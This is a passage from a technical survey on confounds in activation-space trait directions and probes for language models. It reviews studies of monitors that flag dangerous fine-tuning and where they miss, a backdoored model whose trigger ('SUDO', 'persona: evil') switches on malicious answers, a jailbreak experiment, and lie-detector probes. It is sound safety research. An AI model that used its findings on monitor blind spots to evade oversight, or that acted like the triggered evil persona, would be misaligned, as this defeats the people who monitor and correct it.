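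Benign training moved LLaMA nearly three quarters as far as dangerous training did, but produced no misaligned answers. It also moved LLaMA further than dangerous training moved any of the other three models. Using drift to predict misalignment across models would therefore rank this harmless model near the top. Across all checkpoints from these runs, the monitors missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

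Drift size could still explain the separation between dangerous and benign runs. In all four models, the dangerous runs ended with more drift than the benign ones, so a suitable threshold on drift size for each model would also have separated these 24 endpoints. Nghiem and colleagues argue that drift size can't explain the separation, because LLaMA's predicted misalignment under benign training was only 21 per cent of the dangerous prediction, while its drift was 72 per cent as large. But a random forest can turn a modest difference in drift size into a large difference in prediction.

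The earlier runs provide more direct evidence for the profile of seven shifts. Two LLaMA runs had moved equally far along the main axis, but their individual trait shifts differed. The run trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 4.0 per cent, compared with 29.2 per cent for the run trained on subtle misinformation. In the main test, a random forest that used only the distance along this axis missed 18.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, while one that used all seven traits missed 1.8 per cent.

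These results support using a profile of trait shifts to detect dangerous training, if the profile has been calibrated on labelled runs of the same model. They give much less support for reading a single shift as a change in the named trait. The seven directions were not scored separately in the matched experiment, but benign and dangerous training both moved the models along the common axis, so a rise in the power-seeking projection alone could have come from either. The natural comparison is the shift from benign training of the same strength. Even with identical prompts, that comparison may not be fair, because the safe and dangerous answers could also differ in length or style.

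Longer training makes the problem worse. When Nghiem and colleagues trained the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69 per cent of the checkpoints. Adding the step number and the average distance per step reduced false alarms to zero in three models and 2.8 per cent in Gemma. The alarm still flagged every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice. The full profile, used with logistic regression and the step number, was less reliable and flagged 95 per cent of the harmless LLaMA checkpoints.

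A shift also doesn't measure where the model started. In a further test, the original monitor never raised an alarm on models that were already misaligned before the monitored training began. Its inputs were shifts measured from the start of that training, so they began at zero however misaligned the model already was.

### A forecast from the first training step

Nadaf, whose persona subspaces came from reading identical responses behind two system prompts, also tried to forecast the effect of fine-tuning before it happened. The forecast isn't a trait projection, but it has the same weakness. For each question $i$, Nadaf took one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length and computed a margin $M_i$, the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The first training step moves the model's weights in some direction $u$. The forecast is

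$$R_i = \nabla M_i \cdot u ,$$

which estimates how fast that step raises the margin on question $i$.

After training on insecure code, or on the same code presented as teaching material, the actual changes in the margins correlated with this forecast at 0.77 to 0.80. The correlation held from step 20 to step 375. The effect of the harmful data seems to be predictable from the first step.

Nadaf attributes most of the correlation to how movable each prompt's margin is. Some margins shift a lot under almost any training and others hardly shift at all, so a forecast can rank the prompts well without using anything specific to the training data. The forecasts from the two versions of the code correlated with each other at 0.99 across 75 clusters of prompts. The insecure-code forecast correlated with its outcome at 0.77, so the forecast from the teaching version must correlate with that same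 outcome at 0.67 or more, even though it comes from the wrong dataset.

The average forecasts also don't rise with the harmfulness of the data. The first step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192 with the direction toward misaligned answers, while the first step on benign chat had a cosine of 0.0233. Insecure code with the link between prompts and answers broken gave 0.0316. A random direction gave 0.0000029, so a study that compared insecure code only with random directions would have found a very large effect and missed that ordinary chat has a larger one.

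The comparison between the two versions of the code showed a small effect of intent. The insecure version had the higher forecast in 69 per cent of the prompt clusters, by about 7 per cent of what the two forecasts had in common. The models' behaviour after training didn't confirm this effect. Judged misalignment was lower with the insecure version (1.8 to 5.2 per cent) than with the teaching version (4.5 to 8.0 per cent).

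A later experiment by Nadaf resembles the matched sports runs. Training on bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 on average, and training on an equally large and varied benign mixture raised it by 115.2. Most of the rise in this internal measure came from training on varied data, whether bad or benign. The share of answers judged misaligned, however, was 26.9 per cent after the bad mixture and 1.0 per cent after the benign one.

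### Changed text and changed model

When a projection averages over response tokens, a fine-tuning shift has two sources. The fine-tuned model writes different text, and it also computes different activations from any given text. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, separate the two. Let $a_0(x,y)$ be the original model's average activation over a response $y$ to a situation $x$, and let $a_\theta(x,y)$ be the same for the fine-tuned model. The responses that the two models write are $y_0$ and $y_\theta$. The part of the shift that comes from changed text is

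$$D^{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}\big[a_0(x,y_\theta) - a_0(x,y_0)\big] ,$$

and the part that comes from the changed model is

$$D^{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}\big[a_\theta(x,y_\theta) - a_0(x,y_\theta)\big] .$$

The term $a_0(x,y_\theta)$ cancels when the two are added, so they sum to the whole shift. The dot product of each with a trait direction $v$ gives its contribution to the shift along that direction.

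Different confounds affect the two parts. Only the original model computes the activations in $D^{\text{text}}$, so changes inside the network can't affect it, but differences in length, style and topic can. In $D^{\text{model}}$, both models read the same text, which rules out those differences but not the general drift from training.

Kumar and colleagues studied a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which gave advice on personal situations from Reddit. One version was trained to imitate human replies. When the original model processed this version's replies, their average projections were higher than those of its own replies by 2.4 standard deviations on impoliteness, 2.1 on apathy, 1.6 on humour and 1.5 on evil. For versions trained on model-written advice or with reinforcement learning, the shifts stayed within about 0.3 standard deviations on all seven traits.

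These large shifts come entirely from the text. Some of the change in character is probably real, since human raters judged the imitation models' advice more harmful than the original model's. But the writing also changed in other ways. For example, when someone vented about parents who don't understand depression, the imitation model replied with one short sentence, while the original had written a long one with suggestions. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations toward evil may therefore partly reflect the style of Reddit comments.

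The impoliteness direction has some independent support. In the pooled replies of all the models, it separated those that a judge found contemptuous from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98. Kumar and colleagues warn against relying on such pooled results to validate the traits. If most of the contemptuous replies came from the imitation model, any direction that correlated with that model's style would also have a high AUROC.

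Another version was fine-tuned on model-written replies selected to be about as comforting or challenging as the human ones. Kumar and colleagues measured its shift along the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other roles. The changed text contributed only −0.06 standard deviations to the shift, while the changed model contributed about −0.63 on the same text. Processing the replies with only the original model would therefore suggest that the assistant character had barely changed, while comparing the two models on the new replies would suggest that the fine-tuned model had moved away from it.

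The larger number isn't necessarily more accurate. Fine-tuning can change the directions in which a model represents things, so the projection onto the old direction can shift even if the model's assistant character is intact but represented along a slightly different direction. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that either part identifies a cause. The division also depends on the order of the steps. If the fine-tuned model had processed the original replies first, the two parts would generally have had different sizes but the same sum.

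One comparison does address general drift. When the original model's prompt includes labels describing the desired approach, its activations change in a certain direction. The changed-model part of the shift after fine-tuning had a cosine of 0.39 with that direction for the version trained on selected replies, and −0.08 for a version trained on replies written without such guidance. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't produce the resemblance, although the activations in the two cases came from different replies.

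### The evil persona switch

General drift can't explain a difference between two responses from the same fine-tuned model. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model that allows this comparison. In 500 training examples, a trigger such as "SUDO" or "persona: evil" came before the user's question, and the answer was malicious. Another 500 examples had the same questions without the trigger and ordinary helpful answers. The resulting model has a persona switch: it behaves normally until the trigger appears, then expresses the evil trait strongly.

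Su and colleagues projected the model's responses onto an evil persona vector and compared the projections with trait scores from GPT-4.1-mini. Both were near their usual levels without the trigger and rose sharply with it. The researchers describe a clear monotonic relationship and conclude that the projection reliably tracks how strongly the model expresses the trait, though they note that their evidence is correlational.

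The weights are the same in both conditions, so the strength of training and the number of steps are too. But the pattern they describe is a difference between two groups of responses, and the trigger separates the groups perfectly. Suppose half the responses are triggered, and the two groups are six within-group standard deviations apart in both projection and trait score. Even if projection and score are unrelated inside each group, the correlation over all the responses is

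$$r = \frac{6^2/4}{1 + 6^2/4} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9 .$$

A projection that detected only the trigger would give this result. The phrase "persona: evil" even contains the name of the trait.

The difference between the groups therefore leaves open whether the association holds among triggered responses alone. Correlating projections with trait scores within the triggered group would test this, but the group would need some milder responses for the scores to vary enough. A switch model saved early in training might provide them, because the trigger would probably not yet work every time.

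Su and colleagues' jailbreak experiment lacks a similar control, but the data for one may already exist. They gave a model fine-tuned to be evil 100 harmful requests in a framing that suited its character. Successful attempts had much higher projections onto the evil direction than direct requests that failed, but the two groups differ in framing as well as outcome. With the evil framing, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 81 of the 100 requests and did not comply with the other 19. Comparing the projections of these two sets of responses would hold the framing constant, though the sets would still differ in whether the model complied or refused.

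## Matched prompts and partial correlation

A researcher can control for a suspected confound by comparing inputs that match in the confound and differ in the trait, or by measuring the confound and removing its effect statistically. Matching works even on confounds that nobody has measured, but every way of matching leaves something else free to differ.

### What each kind of matching holds fixed

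The text behind a projection has three parts: a system prompt, a user's question and a response. Studies have matched them in three ways:

| Matching | What stays fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, opposed instructions | The question | The wording of the instruction, and the length, style, vocabulary and other traits of the response |
| Same response text, opposed instructions | The question and every token of the response | The wording of the instruction and whatever the model infers from it |
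| Same instructions, different responses | The system prompt and the question | Everything about the response, including how likely it is and whether it follows the instructions |

The standard persona recipe is to ask the same question under opposed instructions. Lu and colleagues applied it to 240 traits. The recipe's strength is that the model writes every response itself, so the activations come from the behaviour of interest. But the responses themselves are not matched.

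Pairing the same response with opposed instructions, as Nadaf did for the persona subspaces, removes every difference in the response text. Several lie detectors also use such pairs. Others keep the instructions fixed and vary the response. For example, in DolusChat, a dataset for training lie detectors, a truthful and a dishonest response follow the same system prompt and user message, so the system prompt alone carries no information about which response is the lie. The truthful response repeats information from the system prompt, and the dishonest one contradicts it.

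Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared probes trained on these kinds of data. They had three models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, each answer was paired with the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could identify the true answers from the system prompt alone. In the second, both answers were paired with the character's prompt, so a probe could tell them apart only by the answers themselves.

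A third test checked whether probes rank correct answers above incorrect ones when only the incorrect ones follow the system prompt. For instance, the system prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and the probe had to rank the correct "(13)" above the incorrect "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0 means that a probe ranks every pair in the wrong order. The two RepE (representation engineering) probes come from different research groups.

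| Probe | Training data | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE, Goldowsky-Dill | Same statements, opposed instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| RepE, Zou | Same statements, opposed instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| DolusChat | Same instructions, different responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | True and false facts, some with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

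The DolusChat probe's results hardly changed when both answers followed the same prompt, as its training data would suggest. But the probe almost always ranked a wrong answer that obeyed the prompt above a right answer that disobeyed it. In its training data, the truthful response is also the one that agrees with the system prompt, so the probe may have learned to detect agreement with the prompt instead of truth.

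The new probe's training data include questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so answering truthfully means disobeying. Von Klinski and colleagues note that the probe's perfect score on the third test is unsurprising, because they designed the data to break the link between truth and obedience. Its score of 0.976 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt is better evidence. The researchers also expect other confounds to remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an existing probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for particular confounds but scored 0.171 with a shared character prompt.

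### Identical replies to true and false claims

For sycophancy, a researcher can keep the reply identical without using opposed instructions. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built 717,080 pairs with identical replies. In one pair, the user asks which political party A. Boovaraghamoorthy belongs to, and guesses an Indian party in one version, which is right, and the German Nazi party in the other, which is wrong. The assistant replies "Yes, that's right" both times, but this is sycophantic only when the guess is wrong.

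Wu and Wei kept only facts that a very small Qwen model judged correctly in both their true and false versions, so that agreement with the false version is less likely to come from ignorance. They presented each fact in ten ways, including a hesitant guess, a claim of expertise and an emotional appeal. Within a pair, the pressure from the user and the length, warmth and vocabulary of the reply are the same.

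The two conversations in each pair differ in whether the user's claim is true. A direction that detected false statements anywhere in a conversation would separate these pairs perfectly, even if it carried no information about how the assistant responds. Adding replies that correct the user would expose such a direction. After a false claim, projections onto a direction that tracks the trait should be high if the assistant agrees and low if it says "No, that's wrong", but a falsehood detector would give high projections in both cases. This ambiguity matters less for Wu and Wei's question, which was how probe error depends on model size and the number of labels, than it would for a trait direction.

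Even a pair that differs in only one name can contain an unintended clue. Some of the facts concern people's given names, and someone who knows nothing about Genichi Kawakami can still guess that "Gen'ichi" is more likely than "Angelo". A classifier given one statement at a time reached an AUC of 0.85 on the given-name statements behind these pairs. Training a classifier only on surface features is an easy way to check any set of matched pairs for such clues.

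### The limit of identical text

Suppose the activation on a response depends on what the system prompt says about the speaker, $P$, and on what the response expresses, $R$:

$$h = P\,p + R\,q + \varepsilon .$$

When the same response follows opposed instructions, $R$ is the same on both sides and cancels. The difference of means is therefore $\Delta P\,p$, with no term in the expression direction $q$. A response can affect the projection only through the overlap between $p$ and $q$. If their cosine is 0.6, a change in what the response expresses moves the projection 60 per cent as far as an equal change in the prompt's instructions. If they are at right angles, a flattering reply and a candid one have the same projection under the same prompt.

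Results from the two RepE probes suggest different answers about how much they overlap. Both probes were fitted on identical statements placed after opposed instructions, yet with a shared character prompt one scored 0.438 and the other 0.824. The probes differ in fitting method, layer and the wording of the dishonest instruction, so the reason for the gap is unclear. After a character's prompt, the true answer is also less likely than the false one and follows the prompt less closely. A probe that responded to either property would do badly, which may help explain the lower score.

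A direction that encodes the description of the speaker could still reveal that a model has taken on a reckless character before it writes anything reckless. But it would be a poor way to find a chatbot's reckless replies when the system prompt is fixed.

A researcher can estimate both directions by crossing instructions with responses. Let $h_{FC}$ be the average activation on candid replies behind flattering instructions, with the instruction named first, and define the other three averages in the same way. The direction for what the response expresses is

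$$u_{\text{response}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_{FF} - h_{FC}) + (h_{CF} - h_{CC})\big] ,$$

and the direction for what the prompt says is

$$u_{\text{prompt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_{FF} - h_{CF}) + (h_{FC} - h_{CC})\big] .$$

A high cosine between the two directions would support using either one for both purposes. However, two of the four combinations are text the model would rarely write, such as a blunt reply after an instruction to flatter. The response direction can still include differences in length and style.

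### The partial correlation formula

When matching is impossible, a researcher can measure the confound and adjust for it. The partial correlation between the projection $s$ and the trait score $J$, controlling for a variable $C$, is

$$r_{sJ\cdot C} = \frac{r_{sJ} - r_{sC}\,r_{JC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sC}^2)(1 - r_{JC}^2)}} .$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that $C$ alone would produce. The denominator rescales the result, because removing $C$ leaves both variables with less variance.

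The residual method gives the same number and extends easily to several controls. The researcher linearly regresses $s$ and $J$ separately on the controls, then correlates the two sets of residuals. This gives the Pearson form. For the Spearman form, the researcher first replaces every numerical value with its rank. A control can also be a category, represented by a set of yes-or-no indicator variables. Gabriel and Wang used a single indicator, for whether an answer was correct.

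*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* uses both forms. Its question is whether the activations from which a steering vector is built predict how well the vector will steer. Each observation is one of 38 datasets at one layer. One candidate predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference of means divided by the variance within the positive and negative sets. Another is the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the contrasts fill. Some datasets and some layers might simply be easier to steer, so the analysis controls for each in turn. These are the correlations with steering success in Qwen3 14B:

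| Predictor | Form | No control | Controlling for layer | Controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Pearson | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Rank | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | Pearson | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Intrinsic dimension | Rank | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.25 |

The signal-to-noise ratio remains fairly well correlated under the controls. When the analysis controls for dataset, its Pearson correlation stays at 0.73 but its rank correlation drops to 0.43, which can happen if a few extreme observations dominate the Pearson value. For intrinsic dimension, one control removes the Pearson correlation and the other nearly doubles it, so the conclusion of a paper that reported only one control would depend on which it chose. The analysis never controls for layer and dataset together, which would have been a stricter test.

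Adjusting for a variable can strengthen a correlation in other settings too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied whether models that write differently make fewer of the same mistakes. The rank correlation between a measure of difference and shared mistakes was −0.148 after controlling for the models' ability, and −0.216 after also controlling for differences in meaning. The same could happen with trait projections if longer replies had lower projections but higher scores. For example, if the raw correlation is 0.30 and length correlates at −0.5 with the projection and 0.5 with the score, the partial correlation is $(0.30 + 0.25)/0.75 \approx 0.73$.

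### Controls measured with error

In the earlier example where the trait is constant, a confound produces a correlation of 0.5 between projections and trait scores. The confound correlates with each of them at $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. If the researcher can measure it perfectly, the partial correlation is

$$r_{sJ\cdot C} = \frac{0.5 - 0.5}{0.5} = 0 ,$$

which is the right answer.

Suppose instead that the confound is flowery language and the researcher has only a rating of it with a reliability of 0.5. The rating correlates with the true confound at 0.71, and therefore with the projection and the score at $0.71 \times 0.71 = 0.5$ each. Controlling for the rating gives

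$$\frac{0.5 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.33 .$$

Two thirds of the false correlation remains after the control. In this example, controlling for a rating with reliability $R$ leaves a partial correlation of $(1-R)/(2-R)$, which is 0.17 for a reliability of 0.8 and 0.09 for 0.9.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream and drowning. Both increase on hot days, and in 120 days of simulated data they correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a highly significant correlation of 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the link was significant after controlling for these ratings 92 per cent of the time.

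More data makes this problem worse, because a larger sample makes the leftover correlation easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a variable with no effect of its own would appear to have one, which should happen 5 per cent of the time. The rate was 48 per cent with 3,000 observations, correlations of 0.3 with the confound and a reliability of 0.4. With 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2, it was 76 per cent. A reliability of 0.8 reduced these rates to 16 and 25 per cent. Trait studies can easily generate thousands of replies, so "significant after controlling for style" is weak evidence if the measure of style is noisy.

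Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly. In the simplest case, the researcher uses Spearman's attenuation formula to correct each correlation with the rating before calculating the partial correlation. With the correct reliability of 0.5, this turns 0.5 back into 0.71 and the partial correlation into 0. But assuming a reliability of 0.4 gives a partial correlation of −0.33, an error as large as the one the correction was supposed to fix. The result is therefore worth reporting for a range of plausible reliabilities.

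A token count can be a poor proxy for the confound even though it has no measurement error. If projections rise with the share of a reply taken up by sympathetic phrases, controlling for the total number of tokens removes only part of the effect.

### Curved effects that a linear control leaves behind

The residual method removes only linear effects. In the earlier example where empathetic replies begin with a sympathetic formula, the average projection of a reply with $n$ tokens is $1 + 20/n$, which is 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 for replies of 20, 50, 100 and 200 tokens. The best straight line through these four points accounts for 66 per cent of the variance, so a linear control for length leaves about a third of the length-related variance in the projections. If a judge's scores followed the same curve, the residuals would correlate perfectly even if the replies did not differ in the trait.

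The rank form would solve this problem because the projection falls steadily as length increases, but it doesn't help when the effect changes direction. In Alam's study of bias heads, the estimated effect of the prompt was positive for one-sentence answers (about 10 tokens) and step-by-step answers (about 384 tokens), but negative for detailed explanations (about 165 tokens).

If the effect of length is nonlinear, a researcher can sort replies into narrow ranges of length and compare projections with scores within each range. This needs more data but doesn't require assuming the shape of the curve. If the effect of length differs between prompts, as it did for the bias heads, the researcher can also fit a separate slope for each prompt.

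### Controlling for part of the trait

The opposite mistake is to remove too much. Flattery takes extra words, so sycophantic replies may be longer because they are sycophantic. Suppose the trait $T$ has variance 1, and length, the projection and the trait score each equal $T$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Here the projection does track the trait, and length has no effect on it. Each pair of variables correlates at 0.5. Controlling for length gives

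$$\frac{0.5 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.33 ,$$

so the control hides a third of a correlation that is entirely genuine.

As in the example with the noisy rating, the three correlations are all 0.5 and the partial correlation is 0.33. The correct answer is 0 in one case, because the trait never varied, and 0.5 in the other, because all the correlation comes from the trait. No analysis of these three correlations can tell the two cases apart, so the researcher has to know, or find out by experiment, whether the control variable is a cause of the projection or a result of the trait.

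Alam's data are an extreme case, because the labelling rule called an answer unfair only if it named one of the groups in the question. Among the one-sentence answers, length and the presence of a group name together explained 53.4 per cent of the variance in the statistic, and adding the fairness label raised this to only 55.8 per cent. This small increase doesn't show that the statistic is unrelated to fairness, because controlling for the group name removes most of what the label means.

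*COMPASS 2.0* (2026), a study of depression, shows how hard such results can be to interpret. It compares scores computed from people's interview answers with their questionnaire totals, then uses ranks to control for interview length and for how closely the answers resemble a list of symptoms. In a sample of 189 people, these controls lowered the correlation for the best of three scoring methods from 0.54 to 0.52. In another sample of 86, they lowered the correlation for a different method from 0.39 to 0.12.

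The second method may have measured little besides length and topic. But depressed people probably talk about their symptoms more, so the control for topic may also have removed real signs of depression. The first result is easier to interpret, because the correlation remained even though the control may have removed too much.

### Choosing controls from a causal diagram

Before choosing controls, a researcher can draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. It should include the trait, the projection, the trait score, the system prompt, the question, and any property of the response that might matter. The rule is to control for a variable if it affects both the projection and the score by routes that don't pass through the trait, and the trait doesn't affect it. For typical variables, this gives:

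| Variable | Place in the diagram | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or question | Affects the trait, and may affect the projection and score directly | Control for it when testing whether the projection tracks the trait |
| Length set by a limit in the request | Affects the projection and score, with no arrow from the trait | Control for it |
| Length that grows with flattery | An effect of the trait that may also affect the projection and score | Report results with and without the control |
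| Coherence | An effect of the trait and of other properties, such as length | Don't control for it or filter by it |

If replies get longer as they get more flattering, a direction that measures only length can look like a sycophancy direction. Controlling for length guards against this, but it also makes a good direction look worse than it is, so the size of the partial correlation is hard to interpret. A value near zero is still a bad sign unless the trait and length are almost perfectly correlated. A direct test is to shorten flattering replies and lengthen candid ones, check that the judge's scores stay about the same, and see whether the projections do too.

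Researchers may draw different diagrams, and the data often aren't enough to determine which is right. Publishing the diagram at least lets a critic point to a specific missing arrow instead of objecting to the controls in general.

### Prompt fixed effects

The system prompt is the easiest confound to control for, because the researcher knows exactly which prompt produced each reply. A regression with prompt fixed effects gives every prompt its own intercept:

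$$s_{pi} = \alpha_p + \beta J_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pi} .$$

Here $s_{pi}$ and $J_{pi}$ are the projection and trait score of reply $i$ to prompt $p$. The intercept $\alpha_p$ absorbs everything that the replies to a prompt have in common, and $\beta$ measures how the projection changes with the score among replies to the same prompt.

The within-prompt correlation is a partial correlation whose controls are indicator variables for the prompts. Regressing the projection and the trait score on these indicators and keeping the residuals subtracts each prompt's average from both.

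In the earlier example with a constant trait and a correlation of 0.5, controlling for a noisy rating of the confound left a correlation of 0.33. If the confound is a property of the prompt, fixed effects remove it completely and leave a correlation of 0. The researcher doesn't need to measure the confound or know what it is. Its effect can also be curved, since $\alpha_p$ can take any value.

When every prompt comes with the same questions, the researcher can remove the average effect of each question as well. With one reply per combination of prompt $p$ and question $k$, the adjusted projection is

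$$\tilde s_{pk} = s_{pk} - \bar s_p - \bar s_k + \bar s ,$$

where $\bar s_p$ and $\bar s_k$ are the averages for the prompt and the question, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. The scores need the same adjustment. This leaves in any effect specific to a combination, such as a cold prompt that makes the model refuse only the questions about illness.

The researcher can remove these effects too by sampling several replies to each combination and subtracting that combination's averages. The replies being compared then follow exactly the same text, as in DolusChat, except that the model wrote them itself. If the model gives almost the same reply every time, there will be little to compare, and the replies that do differ may differ in length or style as well as in the trait.

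Fixed effects don't make the replies independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, as Nghiem and colleagues resampled whole training runs. The relation between projection and score may vary from prompt to prompt, so even a thousand replies to five prompts are weak evidence about the relation on other prompts.

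## Held-out elicitation, null directions and steering tests

Prompt fixed effects help only if the trait varies among replies to the same prompt. Held-out elicitation is another way to deal with confounds. A researcher extracts the direction using one method of eliciting the trait, then tests it on responses elicited by a different method. A confound specific to the first method, such as the phrasing of its instructions, should then be missing from the test.

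### How much a held-out test changes

Held-out tests range from changing only the questions to giving no trait instruction at all:

| Test responses | Confounds removed | Confounds left |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, same instructions | Peculiarities of the extraction questions | Instruction wording, and the style, length and other traits it brings out |
| New topics, same instructions | Also the vocabulary of the extraction topics | The same effects of the instructions |
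| Reworded instructions | The exact phrases of the old instructions | Synonyms, and any style that both wordings ask for |
| Examples of the trait in context | Descriptions of the trait | Copying of the examples' style, length and vocabulary |
| No trait instruction or examples | All effects of eliciting the trait | Topic, length, other traits and judge bias |

Testing a direction on new questions with the same system prompts removes few confounds, because most of them come from the prompts. Suppose five sycophantic prompts shift every activation by $+0.5\,b$ and five candid prompts shift it by $-0.5\,b$, purely because of their wording. The difference of means then includes $b$. With new questions, the two groups of responses still differ by $b$, so their projections separate as before. If the trait scores also differ between the groups, the correlation will be high even if the direction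 contains only $b$.

Changing a prompt's wording seems to be a harder test than changing its examples, at least for behaviour. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much 57 persona attributes, such as risk tolerance, shift a model's choice between two answers. They fitted multipliers describing how training had changed each attribute's effect, then tested them on new prompts. After rewording, newly fitted multipliers predicted the answers better than rescaled old ones in all six pairs of models. When only the examples changed, the old multipliers still improved on a single shared multiplier in four of the six pairs. They measured answers rather than activations, so the results don't show how much rewording would lower a correlation with projections.

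Eliciting a trait through examples can produce quite a different direction from eliciting it through descriptions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built three "evil" vectors for the base version of OLMo-3 7B, which had not been trained as an assistant. One came from descriptions of an evil character, one from example dialogues and one from example stories. Every pairwise cosine was below 0.5, so moving an activation one unit along one vector would change its projection onto another by less than half a unit.

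The vectors still steered fairly well across formats. The story vector raised evil scores in dialogues by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the dialogue vector. The dialogue vector raised scores in stories by only 3.7 points, which was not significant. These results only concern steering, and the low cosines are a reason to test separately whether each vector's projections follow the trait scores in the other formats.

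Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested projections on new material. They built a sycophancy direction by having Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer, and as candid ones, such as a critic. They built a deception direction in the same way, then projected the model's responses to ten existing deception and sycophancy datasets onto these directions. The directions gave useful classifications without any training on those datasets.

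Their sycophancy results also show why one new dataset is not enough. The five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and probes trained on raw activations transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Projecting the activations onto the main persona directions before training improved transfer between the clusters. However, the sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 items. With 11 items in each class, an AUC of 0.70 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.92.

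### Removing preference directions one at a time

The danger of testing on familiar topics is especially clear in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, two tasks at a time and let it choose which one to complete. From these choices they computed a utility for each task, which is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of the user's message. The utilities come from the model's choices, so a judge model's biases cannot inflate the probe's correlation with them.

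The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of unseen tasks at 0.867. Training on 13 of the 14 topics and testing on the omitted one, for each topic in turn, gave a correlation of 0.834 over the combined predictions. A probe trained on embeddings from a separate text encoder did worse in both tests, especially on unseen topics. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about its preferences that is hard to get from the task's wording alone.

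Gilg and colleagues then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. As they removed directions, the correlation barely changed on unseen tasks from familiar topics, but on unseen topics it collapsed after the first removal. They conclude that the later directions encode confounds specific to the topics in the training data.

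Topic alone could produce a high correlation. Suppose that topic accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in utilities, because most fiction tasks have high utility and most harmful ones have low utility. A direction that encoded only the average utility of each topic would then correlate with utility at $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ across familiar topics. It could not rank two fiction tasks or predict the average utility of a topic absent from training. An in-distribution correlation of 0.8 could therefore come from a direction that represents the model's preferences or from one that encodes only topic averages.

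Gilg and colleagues do not claim that their direction is unique. The direction they found after the first removal predicted preferences under new persona prompts almost as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. Testing with new persona prompts would therefore not have revealed the problem that appeared on unseen topics. The tests in the table above check for different confounds, so passing one near the bottom does not guarantee passing those above it.

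They also tested whether the projection changes when the model's preferences do. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions and followed each request with a response that carried it out. Under the default prompt, the harmless conversations scored higher by 4.52 on the probe's scale. Under a prompt to adopt an evil persona, the harmful ones scored higher by 1.15. The text-encoder probe still scored the harmless ones higher under the evil prompt, so the content of the conversations doesn't easily explain the reversal. This is close to a test of tracking because the requests and responses stay fixed, but the persona instruction before them still differs.

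The results were mixed when preferences changed through fine-tuning. The original direction for a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, correlated at only −0.10 with the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. A probe trained on the sadist version's own activations reached 0.71, so those activations did contain information about its preferences. Preference directions did transfer in fine-tuned characters built on Llama-3.1-8B. A direction that tracks changes caused by a prompt may therefore miss changes caused by training, so anyone planning to monitor fine-tuning with it would need to test it on fine-tuned models.

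### Occupational roles across question domains

In the preference study, Gilg and colleagues checked for topic effects after training the probe. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, tried to remove topic effects while building the directions. They wanted vectors for six occupational roles, including a cashier, a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer and a corporate law professor. If a lawyer answers only legal questions, the responses are full of legal vocabulary, so a vector built from them could represent the topic of law rather than the lawyer role.

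They therefore had every role answer the same 90 questions, 15 from its own domain and 75 from the domains of the other roles. For each question $i$ and role $r$, they subtracted the activation recorded when the model answered the same question under its default prompt:

$$\tilde h_{r,i} = h_{r,i} - h_{\text{default},i} .$$

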